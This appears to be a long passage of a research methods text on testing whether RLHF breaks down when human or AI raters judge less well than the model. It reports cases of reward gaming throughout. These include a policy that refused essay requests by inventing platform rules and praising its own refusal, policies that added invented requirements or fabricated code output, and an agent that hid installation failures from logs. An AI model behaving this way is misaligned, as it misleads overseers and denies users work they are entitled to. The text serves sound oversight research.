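If an answer key covers only final answers, it can't be used to distinguish knowledge from luck. On a question with two options, a policy that guesses at random is right half the time. A rater who finds a real mistake in its argument and rejects the answer may be marked wrong because the answer happened to be correct. Mostly sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. On one physics question that Ansari and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the three numbers it needed in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. A rater who checked each step of the physics but skipped the last line would have approved a wrong answer for fairly good reasons.

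Raters can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues argue that most research on helping judges has measured only whether they accept or reject solutions correctly, with little attention to whether they find the actual flaw. A judge who rejects flawed solutions because they look untidy will do well only until the policy learns to write tidy ones that are still wrong. Their datasets therefore include expert notes on what is wrong in each flawed solution. They also point to PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions, as a resource for grading the reasoning itself.

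Labelling each step of a solution takes far more work than checking the final answer, and a policy in training keeps producing new solutions that nobody has labelled. A less laborious compromise is to grade all final answers automatically, choose questions whose answers nobody could guess, and have experts read the reasoning in a sample of solutions from each stage of training.

### Experts as the source of truth

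When no program can check the work, experimenters can ask experts and give them all the time they need. Sandwiching relies on this, since the experts have to know more than both the raters and the model. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike warned that the approach will eventually stop working because there will be nobody better left to hire.

Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated scoring guide, yet their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually consider 0.40 the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their differences were also consistent,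 with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings with coherent but incompatible approaches, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged.

Averaging such ratings produces a number that may reflect none of the experts' views, so a rater who departs from it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but wouldn't make it true. Three people are a small sample, but their disagreement is enough to show that training and a shared scoring guide don't guarantee agreement. An experimenter can have experts answer separately and keep only the questions on which they agree, but this favours clear-cut cases.

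Sometimes no single expert knows the answer, but each can rule something out. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin and colleagues worked out how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge. Each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, the experimenter can rule out that field's option.

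A model that answers correctly never picks the excluded option. When it answers incorrectly, it has chosen one of $K-1$ wrong options, and the random choice of specialist makes each of them equally likely to be the excluded one. The model therefore picks the excluded option in a share $(1-A)/(K-1)$ of cases, where $A$ is its accuracy. If $q$ is the share of cases in which it avoids that option, then

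$$A = 1 - (K-1)(1-q)$$

For example, a model that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time on questions with four choices has an estimated accuracy of 70%. The estimate is right on average but noisy. To make it as precise as $n$ full answers would, the experimenter needs

$$n\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

exclusions. That is nearly four times as many for the model in the example, but 71 times as many for one with 20% accuracy on questions with 16 choices.

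On a medical exam benchmark, 300 exclusions gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same as the model's score on the full set of known answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary answers, and its typical error was about 16 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, which found workflows that outperformed hand-designed ones. They derived all the exclusions from known answers, so the experiments don't show how often real specialists would exclude the right option by mistake.

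The method gives an overall accuracy but doesn't show which answers are right. An experimenter testing RLHF could still work out the false positive rate by applying the formula separately to the answers that raters accepted and those they rejected, then combining the two results. She would need enough exclusions in each group and questions with a fixed list of options.

### Planted flaws and delayed answers

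In his talk, Leike proposed another method for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Someone deliberately adds a flaw, which he called a tamper, to an AI's response. The experimenter may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is almost certainly worse, so a competent rater should prefer the original. Leike's main caveat was that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that natural-looking ones are hard to make. As a next step, he suggested training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible.

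OpenAI used planted flaws on a large scale in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors added bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it during a review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. On average, the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than a comparison set of ChatGPT's own bugs. But the comparison set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, so it left out the natural errors that matter most in a study of what raters miss.

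Experimenters can plant flaws to measure how many faults raters overlook, and can give raters the same set before and after the policy's training to see whether the raters have changed. But planted flaws can't show whether the policy's new outputs are correct. A policy trained on approval may start making kinds of errors that no contractor thought to plant, so experimenters still need tasks with full answers to see whether the policy's own mistakes are becoming more convincing.

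Forecasting questions, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, have answers that arrive later, so raters can judge only the reasoning when they give their ratings. A good forecast can turn out wrong, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. The experimenter therefore has to score stated probabilities over many questions. Waiting for outcomes also makes ground-truth training slow, but researchers can instead use past events that the policy's training data doesn't cover. The AlphaCode team took the same precaution with code, using only training data published before the first validation problem appeared.

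### A stronger model in place of the truth

The most convenient source of ground truth is a model more capable than the judge that supplies the reward. It can grade essays and answers to everyday requests, which have no answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and found a serious weakness in it.

The researchers' "gold-standard" judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning. Each small judge supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.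 The gold judge then graded the policies on 1,000 new requests.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed ordinary over-optimisation. Their training reward climbed towards the maximum of 9, but their gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold scores rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. These curves alone would suggest that the policies had learned to meet the gold judge's standards and that better judges had solved over-optimisation.

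When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned this kind of essay. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

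The trick also worked on a judge not used in training, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of responses on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative writing section, the policy scored 89.6%, above Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 86.2% there, almost as high as o3. This second policy had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and mark down the competing response for not meeting them.

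Measuring the small judges' agreement with the gold judge before training policies against them would not have revealed the danger. On a fixed set of responses, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet only the reasoning judge produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. Reasoning judges that had not been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that fooled only the judge used to train them. Perhaps imitation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so that tricks a policy learned against the small judge also worked on the gold judge.

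Agreement between the gold judge and GPT-4.1 was no protection either. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which uses AI evaluators to grade attempts at unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, cautions that evaluators may share errors, so their agreement alone doesn't establish their false positive rate. A model is safer as a grader when it only has to check whether an output matches a known answer, as Ansari and colleagues used one after their physicists had corrected the answer keys. If the model has to judge quality without a known answer, people need to read outputs from the end of training, when the policy has had the most time to learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

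## Making the raters weaker than the model

After choosing a task, an experimenter needs raters who judge it less well than the policy can learn to do it. The dispute is about people overseeing an AI more capable than every expert, and nobody can hire such raters yet. Researchers instead weaken today's raters to create a similar competence gap, but each method reproduces only part of the future problem.

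| Method | Future shortfall it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit non-experts | People don't understand the work they judge | Work that no expert understands either |
| Limit the raters' time | AI produces more than people can read | Flaws that people would miss however long they looked |
| Withhold part of the evidence | People can't see everything an AI did | Evidence that people see and misread |
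| Flip correct labels at a set rate | Slips and careless ratings | Mistakes that a policy can learn to cause |
| Use a smaller or handicapped AI judge | A supervisor less able than the policy at many things | Human misconceptions and human common sense |

### Non-experts between the model and the experts

Cotra designed research around non-experts in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She suspected that GPT-3 had absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate those strangers. She asked how people who know less than a model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

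Her answer was sandwiching, which places the model between a group of people less capable than it and a group more capable. In one of her examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short programs, using demonstrations and feedback. People who can't program then try to train a model to the same standard. In another, people who know only one of two languages, and perhaps have a dictionary, try to train a model to translate between them as well as one trained by fluent speakers. The experts don't help the non-experts, and their work is used only for comparison.

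Cotra wanted to find ways to help the weaker group, such as models that explain technical terms. Researchers can use the same setup without that help to test plain RLHF. Non-experts rate the outputs, the policy trains on their ratings, and researchers use the experts' answers to check what it has learned.

At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried out part of the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. They could ask a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters anything they liked. Each test had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant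 and another 100 without it.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the AI assistant did better together than either did alone. But the experiment did not train a model on people's ratings. The assistant stayed the same throughout and was not rewarded for convincing anyone, so the results don't show what a model would learn from these people's approval. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising an AI on problems that nobody has solved would not have those answers.

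The participants were sometimes confident in wrong answers, which is a warning for experiments that do train on ratings. With the assistant's help, their confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Even when the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of MMLU questions and 12% of QuALITY questions. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them.

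The table leaves out one participant from each test. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the assistant, so they had no competence gap. Bowman and colleagues removed their data and acknowledged that this made it harder to observe cases where the assistant failed to help. Later experimenters can avoid the problem by screening raters on separate questions, with a cut-off fixed in advance.

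### Time limits and divided attention

A time limit creates a gap between the raters and the model even if the raters are competent. Wen and colleagues used limits of 3 and 10 minutes. The experimenter can later let the same people finish their evaluations and see which verdicts change. But a time limit is a weak imitation of a future in which raters can't recognise a model's flaws, because a rater who would find the flaw in an hour is able to recognise it.

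Hurried raters do more than make extra mistakes. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why raters might split evenly between two answers. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. A standard reward model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing describes the odds of a rater's choice by

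$$\log\frac{P(\text{rater prefers } A)}{P(\text{rater prefers } B)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the real difference in quality, $\beta$ measures how much of it the rater's attention picks up, and $\eta$ covers habits such as preferring a familiar format. If $\beta$ is zero, a large difference in quality has no effect on the choice.

When raters' attention varies from pair to pair, a reward model can rank answers in the wrong order even if the majority is right about each pair. In Xing's example, answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. With one choice of numbers, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's faults are obvious only next to B. If raters see each pair equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, and the policy learns to produce answers like B.

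Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this ranking. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate quality from attention and habit. Even when attention is known, the number of ratings needed to tell which of two answers is better grows roughly as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so halving attention quadruples that number.

Raters' response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to pick which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. This was a test of eyesight, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to people judging essays or code. However, an experiment can record response times with almost no extra effort.

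### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some raters have all the skill and time they need but can't see everything the AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards in this case. Their imaginary rater judges each attempt by what she believes probably happened, given what she can see. RLHF then favours the policy whose work looks best to her, even if another policy does better work.

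In the simplest example, an AI agent has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA with normal logging or suppress the error messages, in which case a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. The driver is worth 1 point and a working copy of CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, and in this version hiding the failure subtracts 1 more because the rater dislikes concealment.

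If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the two policies are really worth

$$\text{normal logging: } \tfrac12(11) + \tfrac12(-4) = 3.5 \qquad \text{hiding errors: } \tfrac12(11) + \tfrac12(-5) = 3$$

After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the driver. The rater knows that the agent may have stopped after installing the driver, for a total of 1 point, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. If she finds these equally likely, she values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 she gives to a visible failure. To her, hiding errors therefore looks worth

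$$\tfrac12(11) + \tfrac12(-2) = 4.5$$

while normal logging still looks worth 3.5. RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although the rater would prefer the other one if she could see everything. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It doesn't require any intention to deceive.

A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide failures. In this example, the incentive disappears once she thinks the probability that a silent log means a hidden failure is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the penalty for hiding were 5 points instead of 1, a probability above 50% would be enough.

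A rater's suspicion can also cause a problem that Lang and colleagues call overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to prove that it succeeded. In their second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log that annoys the rater. With a 50% chance of success, installing quietly is worth 3 points on average and installing with the detailed log is worth 2.5. But a rater who sees only a 10% chance that silence means success values the quiet policy at 0.75, so RLHF trains the agent to use the detailed log. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success causes a worse problem, because skipping NumPy altogether then looks worth 5.5 points when it is worth only 1.

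Lang and colleagues proved that these examples are part of a general pattern. If the truly best policy doesn't look best to the rater, the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater whose observations follow directly from what happened. Experiments with simulated raters produced the predicted behaviour in almost every case, but the researchers didn't test people or language models.

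The rater in these examples also never learns how the policy behaves. If she knew that it always suppressed errors, she would take a lack of reported errors as a sign of failure, and hiding them would no longer improve its ratings. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance what raters may know about the policy and whether they later learn which of their verdicts were wrong.

Withholding evidence from raters differs from choosing raters who lack skill. The rater of the CUDA installation would judge it correctly if she saw the full record, and a suspiciously short log gives her a reason to be careful. An unskilled rater can read every line and still not realise that she has missed anything. Training rewards the policy for hiding failures in the first case and for making wrong work look right in full view in the second. An experiment that finds only the first behaviour therefore provides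 little evidence about the second.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Flipping labels requires no raters. A program grades each output correctly, then reverses a chosen share of the grades. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye did this with unit test results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), but warned that such controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots.

Random errors weaken the reward without changing its direction. If raters accept a share $t$ of correct outputs and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a correct output receives $t - f$ more reward on average than a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the policy will improve when this difference, known as Youden's J, is above zero, learn nothing when it is zero, and get worse when it is below zero.

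Models have learned despite many random errors in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, and random errors can also lower final accuracy if training has a fixed budget or a penalty for drift.

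The results with random errors don't carry over to errors that follow a pattern. Suppose raters accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If they choose which wrong answers to accept at random, each wrong answer earns 0.4 on average and each correct one 0.9, so training favours correct answers. But if 40% of wrong answers have a neat layout at the start, and the raters accept all of those and reject the other wrong answers, a neat wrong answer earns 1, more than the average correct answer. J is 0.5 in both cases before training, but in the second case the policy can earn more by making its wrong answers neat.

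In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker of sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, which reached about 90% accuracy when the checker made no mistakes. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed progress, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector.

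Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker approved any output that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising early, at 64% in the run that Gupta and Joshi cite. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. The models could add "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to include "python" they wrote code and made up its output instead of calculating.

Few people would approve an answer because of one word. These experiments show what a policy can do with a consistent error, but they don't show how consistent real raters' errors are. Flipped labels can help to answer that. The experimenter trains a second policy using a program that accepts the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong answers as the weak raters did at the start, but picks which ones at random. If the policy trained on real ratings ends up much worse, the pattern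 in the raters' mistakes is the likely cause.

### AI judges and shared blind spots

An experimenter can set an AI judge's ability by choosing a smaller model, preventing it from reasoning before it answers, or hiding the source text. But the judge and the policy were trained on similar text and may have learned the same falsehoods. Adding more judges gives limited help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

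If the judge shares the policy's false beliefs, it will accept many wrong answers from the start, and training won't push the policy to correct them. This resembles one future risk, in which people and AI hold the same misconception, but it isn't evidence that the policy has learned to mislead anyone. The experimenter can check for shared beliefs by having the judge answer the questions itself, and by comparing how often it accepts wrong answers from the policy and from an unrelated model on the same questions. If the judge is much more lenient towards the policy before training, she should use one from another model family.

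AI judges can also fail in ways that people wouldn't. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve responses that began like a piece of reasoning. After the policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:", which any person would have rejected. This collapse came from a peculiar fault in the judge, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence that people lose control of a policy that exceeds their competence. Researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by showing human raters a sample of outputs during training.

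### Calibrating the raters before training

A weakened rater may turn out to be useless or not weak at all. The experimenter should find out before she trains anything, because a change to the raters halfway through would make the early and late results impossible to compare. She can proceed as follows:

1. Measure unaided accuracy. Raters answer a separate set of questions themselves, under the same limits on time and evidence as in the experiment but without seeing the policy's work. Compare their score with what the policy achieves after ground-truth training. If the raters do as well, there may be no competence gap.
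2. Measure both acceptance rates. Take outputs from the starting model, grade them by the ground truth, and have raters accept or reject them without learning the answers. This gives the true positive rate, $t$, and the false positive rate, $f$.
3. Adjust the difficulty. If $t - f$ is close to zero, give raters more time, evidence or training. If it is close to one, weaken them further. Measure again on new outputs after each change.
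4. Look for patterns. Have at least two raters judge the same outputs, and compare the error rates for easy and hard questions and for different kinds of mistake.
5. Remove the handicap for a sample of outputs. Raters get unlimited time or the full evidence, or experts take their place. If the errors remain, the instructions or the answer key may be at fault.

Measuring raters' unaided accuracy can't replace measuring how often they accept the policy's answers, because judging an answer may be easier or harder than finding one. Acceptance rates, in turn, don't measure how much a rater knew before she read the policy's explanation. A rater who answers half the questions correctly by herself would look moderately competent on that measure alone, but if she also accepts 80% of wrong answers when the policy explains them, she is easy to persuade.

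The second step needs a fair number of outputs. If raters accept 180 of 200 correct outputs and 80 of 200 wrong ones, then $t$ is 90%, give or take 4 points, and $f$ is 40%, give or take 7 points. The margins are wider if only a few raters judge the outputs, since people differ in strictness. The mix of correct and wrong outputs should match what raters will see in training, because raters who expect good work may accept more outputs.

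Having two raters judge the same outputs shows whether their errors are random. If each accepts 40% of wrong outputs independently, both will accept the same wrong output 16% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, this rises to 40%. A rate near 40% means that raters reliably approve some wrong outputs, so a policy could learn to produce more of them.

The experimenter should calibrate on outputs from the policy she will train, because a rater who catches one model's mistakes may miss another's. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which an AI judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Neither model had been trained against the judge, so a policy's errors can become harder to catch just because the policy has become more capable.

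Even careful calibration can't predict how training will end. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers that were close enough to the true value, and training levelled off early. When they narrowed the range to answers on one side of the true value, the checker made fewer errors at the start but produced worse policies, probably because it taught them to guess consistently too high or too low. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates again on the policy's outputs at the end of training, and testing AI judges beforehand with outputs designed to fool them. Testing human raters with such outputs would also be useful. If their false positive rate rises from 40% to 70% when a capable model is asked to defend wrong answers as persuasively as it can, the experimenter knows before training that these raters can be misled and by roughly how much.

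## Measuring approval against correctness as training and capability grow

Calibration before training measures $t$, the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and $f$, the share of wrong outputs they accept. Training can change both, along with the policy's correctness, $c$, so the experimenter has to work out how much each contributed to any rise in approval.

### Where a rise in approval comes from

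Rearranging the formula for approval, $A$, gives

$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f = f + c\,(t-f)$$

Suppose the policy replaces a wrong answer with a correct one. Raters accept the wrong answer with probability $f$ and the correct one with probability $t$, so each extra point of correctness adds $t-f$ points of approval. Each extra point of $f$ adds $1-c$ points, because more convincing errors help only on questions that the policy gets wrong. Each extra point of $t$ adds $c$ points. In the notation of calculus,

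$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial c} = t-f \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial f} = 1-c \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial t} = c$$

In the invented case below, approval rises by more than 12 points during training.

| | Before | After | Added to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, $c$ | 50% | 52% | 0.64 points |
| Correct outputs accepted, $t$ | 80% | 84% | 2.04 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted, $f$ | 40% | 60% | 9.80 points |
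| Approval, $A$ | 60% | 72.48% | 12.48 points |

The last column multiplies each change by the average of its weight before and after training. For correctness, the weight $t-f$ falls from 40% to 24%, an average of 32%, and 32% of 2 points is 0.64, so better answers account for less than one point of the rise in approval. Anyone who assumed that the raters' error rates hadn't changed would conclude from the approval rate that correctness had reached 81%.

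The weights also show what training rewards. At the start of this example, a one-point rise in $f$ adds 0.5 points to the policy's reward, and a one-point rise in correctness adds 0.4. By the end, these gains are 0.48 and 0.24. As wrong answers become more convincing, correct answers lose much of their advantage, which slows further progress. On an easier task, where the policy is already right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in $f$ would add only 0.1 points. The incentive to produce convincing errors is therefore largest on tasks that the policy mostly fails.

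This matters for the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, which predicts that rating errors affect only the speed of learning. As long as $t-f$ stays above zero, accuracy should eventually reach the level it would with perfect rewards. But that prediction treats $t$ and $f$ as constants, and the researchers acknowledge that both may drift as the policy changes. Even with constant rates, $t-f$ alone doesn't determine how well the policy does. Gupta and Joshi point to two runs in the same study's programming experiments that both had a $t-f$ of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with no errors. Experimenters should therefore report both rates as well as their difference.

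### Comparing the same kind of wrong answer

$f$ can rise without any answer becoming more convincing, so a rise does not by itself show that the policy has learned to mislead its raters. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and raters accept 20% of wrong answers to the easy ones and 60% of wrong answers to the hard ones. If a policy gets half of each group wrong, raters accept 40 of its 100 wrong answers, so $f$ is 40%. Training then improves the policy only on easy questions, leaving 10 easy and 50 hard ones wrong. At the same acceptance rates, raters accept 32 of its 60 wrong answers, and $f$ rises to 53%.

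The remedy is to compare wrong answers to the same questions. Yefan Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Variation in Verification*, which compared how well AI judges catch different models' mistakes. They sampled 64 answers per question from every model and measured how often the judges rejected wrong answers, using only questions that every model had got wrong at least once. An experiment on training can apply the same rule to the policy before and after training. In the example above, the matched comparison would give 20% and 60% at both stages, so it would show no change. Questions that the policy still gets wrong after training tend to be hard, which makes the matched rate higher than the overall one, but this affects both stages equally.

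*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of each wrong answer rather than of the judge. So even when the questions are matched, the experimenter has to collect the policy's own errors at each stage. Synthetic errors, or errors from a third model, would not show how that chance changes between stages.

Two further precautions take little effort. Raters may become stricter or more lenient over the weeks of an experiment, so the experimenter should shuffle early and late outputs together and have the same raters judge them in one sitting. When the policy gives the same wrong final answer before and after training, she can also compare how often raters accept it. If they accept the wrong answer "7" more often after training, for example, the explanation has become more persuasive. If the acceptance rate for each wrong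 answer stays level while the overall $f$ rises, the policy has moved to wrong answers that raters already found plausible.

### Two summary measures

Plain accuracy is a poor summary of how well raters judge. If 90% of outputs are correct, a rater who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. The Matthews correlation avoids this problem. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the output is correct and whether raters accept it, and in the notation used here it equals

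$$\phi = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{A\,(1-A)}}$$

A correlation of 1 means the verdicts match the truth perfectly, and 0 means they carry no information about it. By convention, a rater who accepts everything scores 0. In the invented case, the correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.27 while approval rises, so a user who relies on the raters' verdicts is worse informed after training.

The correlation depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters. With $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 40%, it is 0.52 when half the outputs are correct, but only 0.33 when 95% are. If a policy became much better, the correlation could therefore fall even though the raters' judgement hadn't changed. The correlation is useful for describing how informative a verdict is at one moment, but matched values of $t$ and $f$ are better for tracking change.

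Neither measure shows what the policy could have learned from a better reward. For that, the experimenter needs the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{c_{\text{raters}} - c_{\text{start}}}{c_{\text{truth}} - c_{\text{start}}}$$

where the three values are correctness after training on ratings, before training, and after ground-truth training. In the invented case, correctness rose from 50% to 52%. If ground-truth training had reached 90%, the policy recovered 5% of the gap and the ratings were probably what held it back. If ground-truth training had reached only 52%, it recovered all of the gap, and the small gain reflects the limits of the model or the training method. The measure becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a gap of 2 points, a measurement error of 1 point shifts the result by 50 percentage points.

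### Three things that can grow

People who say that RLHF will fail "at scale" may have any of three changes in mind.

| What grows | What the experimenter holds fixed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: the policy trains for longer on the same reward | Starting model and raters | Distance from the starting model, and training reward |
| Policy ability: a better model takes the policy's place | Raters and amount of training | Correctness after ground-truth training |
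| Rater weakness: the raters judge less well | Policy and amount of training | $t$ and $f$ on a fixed set of outputs |

When AI companies train larger models for longer on tasks that people find harder to judge, they change capability, training length and task difficulty at once. An experiment has to vary them separately, because they may have different effects. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find an error in the reward. A more capable model's mistakes may be harder to spot even if it is never trained against the raters.

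### More training on the same reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of overoptimisation. The researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counted as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's choices, then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's gold score.

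They optimised in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning. The second, best-of-$n$ sampling, doesn't change the model at all: it generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For both, they measured the distance $d$ from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. True reward, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

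The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they wear off, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, true reward peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ would do best at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers.

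Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting model, because it implies that true reward rises infinitely steeply there. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could train against them for longer before true reward fell. Penalizing drift from the starting model had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. At any given distance from that model, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it.

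Distance from the starting model isn't a fair way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. Plotting true reward against training reward makes them look more alike. An experiment on raters should record both distance and training reward, since a policy can move far from its starting model in ways that affect neither approval nor correctness.

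The researchers also tried two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training. The researchers expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner, but true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both policies, and the gap between training reward and true reward was also similar. This is mildly encouraging for the use of RLHF with larger models, but the evidence is thin because two sizes can't establish a trend. The researchers also thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

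The formulas leave out how much feedback the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues had varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule, except that fewer than about 2,000 left the reward model barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

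where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. A policy that has to stay close to its starting model can't be very selective, which limits the gain to something proportional to $\sqrt{K}$. But being selective is useless without knowing which answers are good, and $M$ comparisons can only provide information about at most $2M$ answers. The best of that many random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, so more data helps very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

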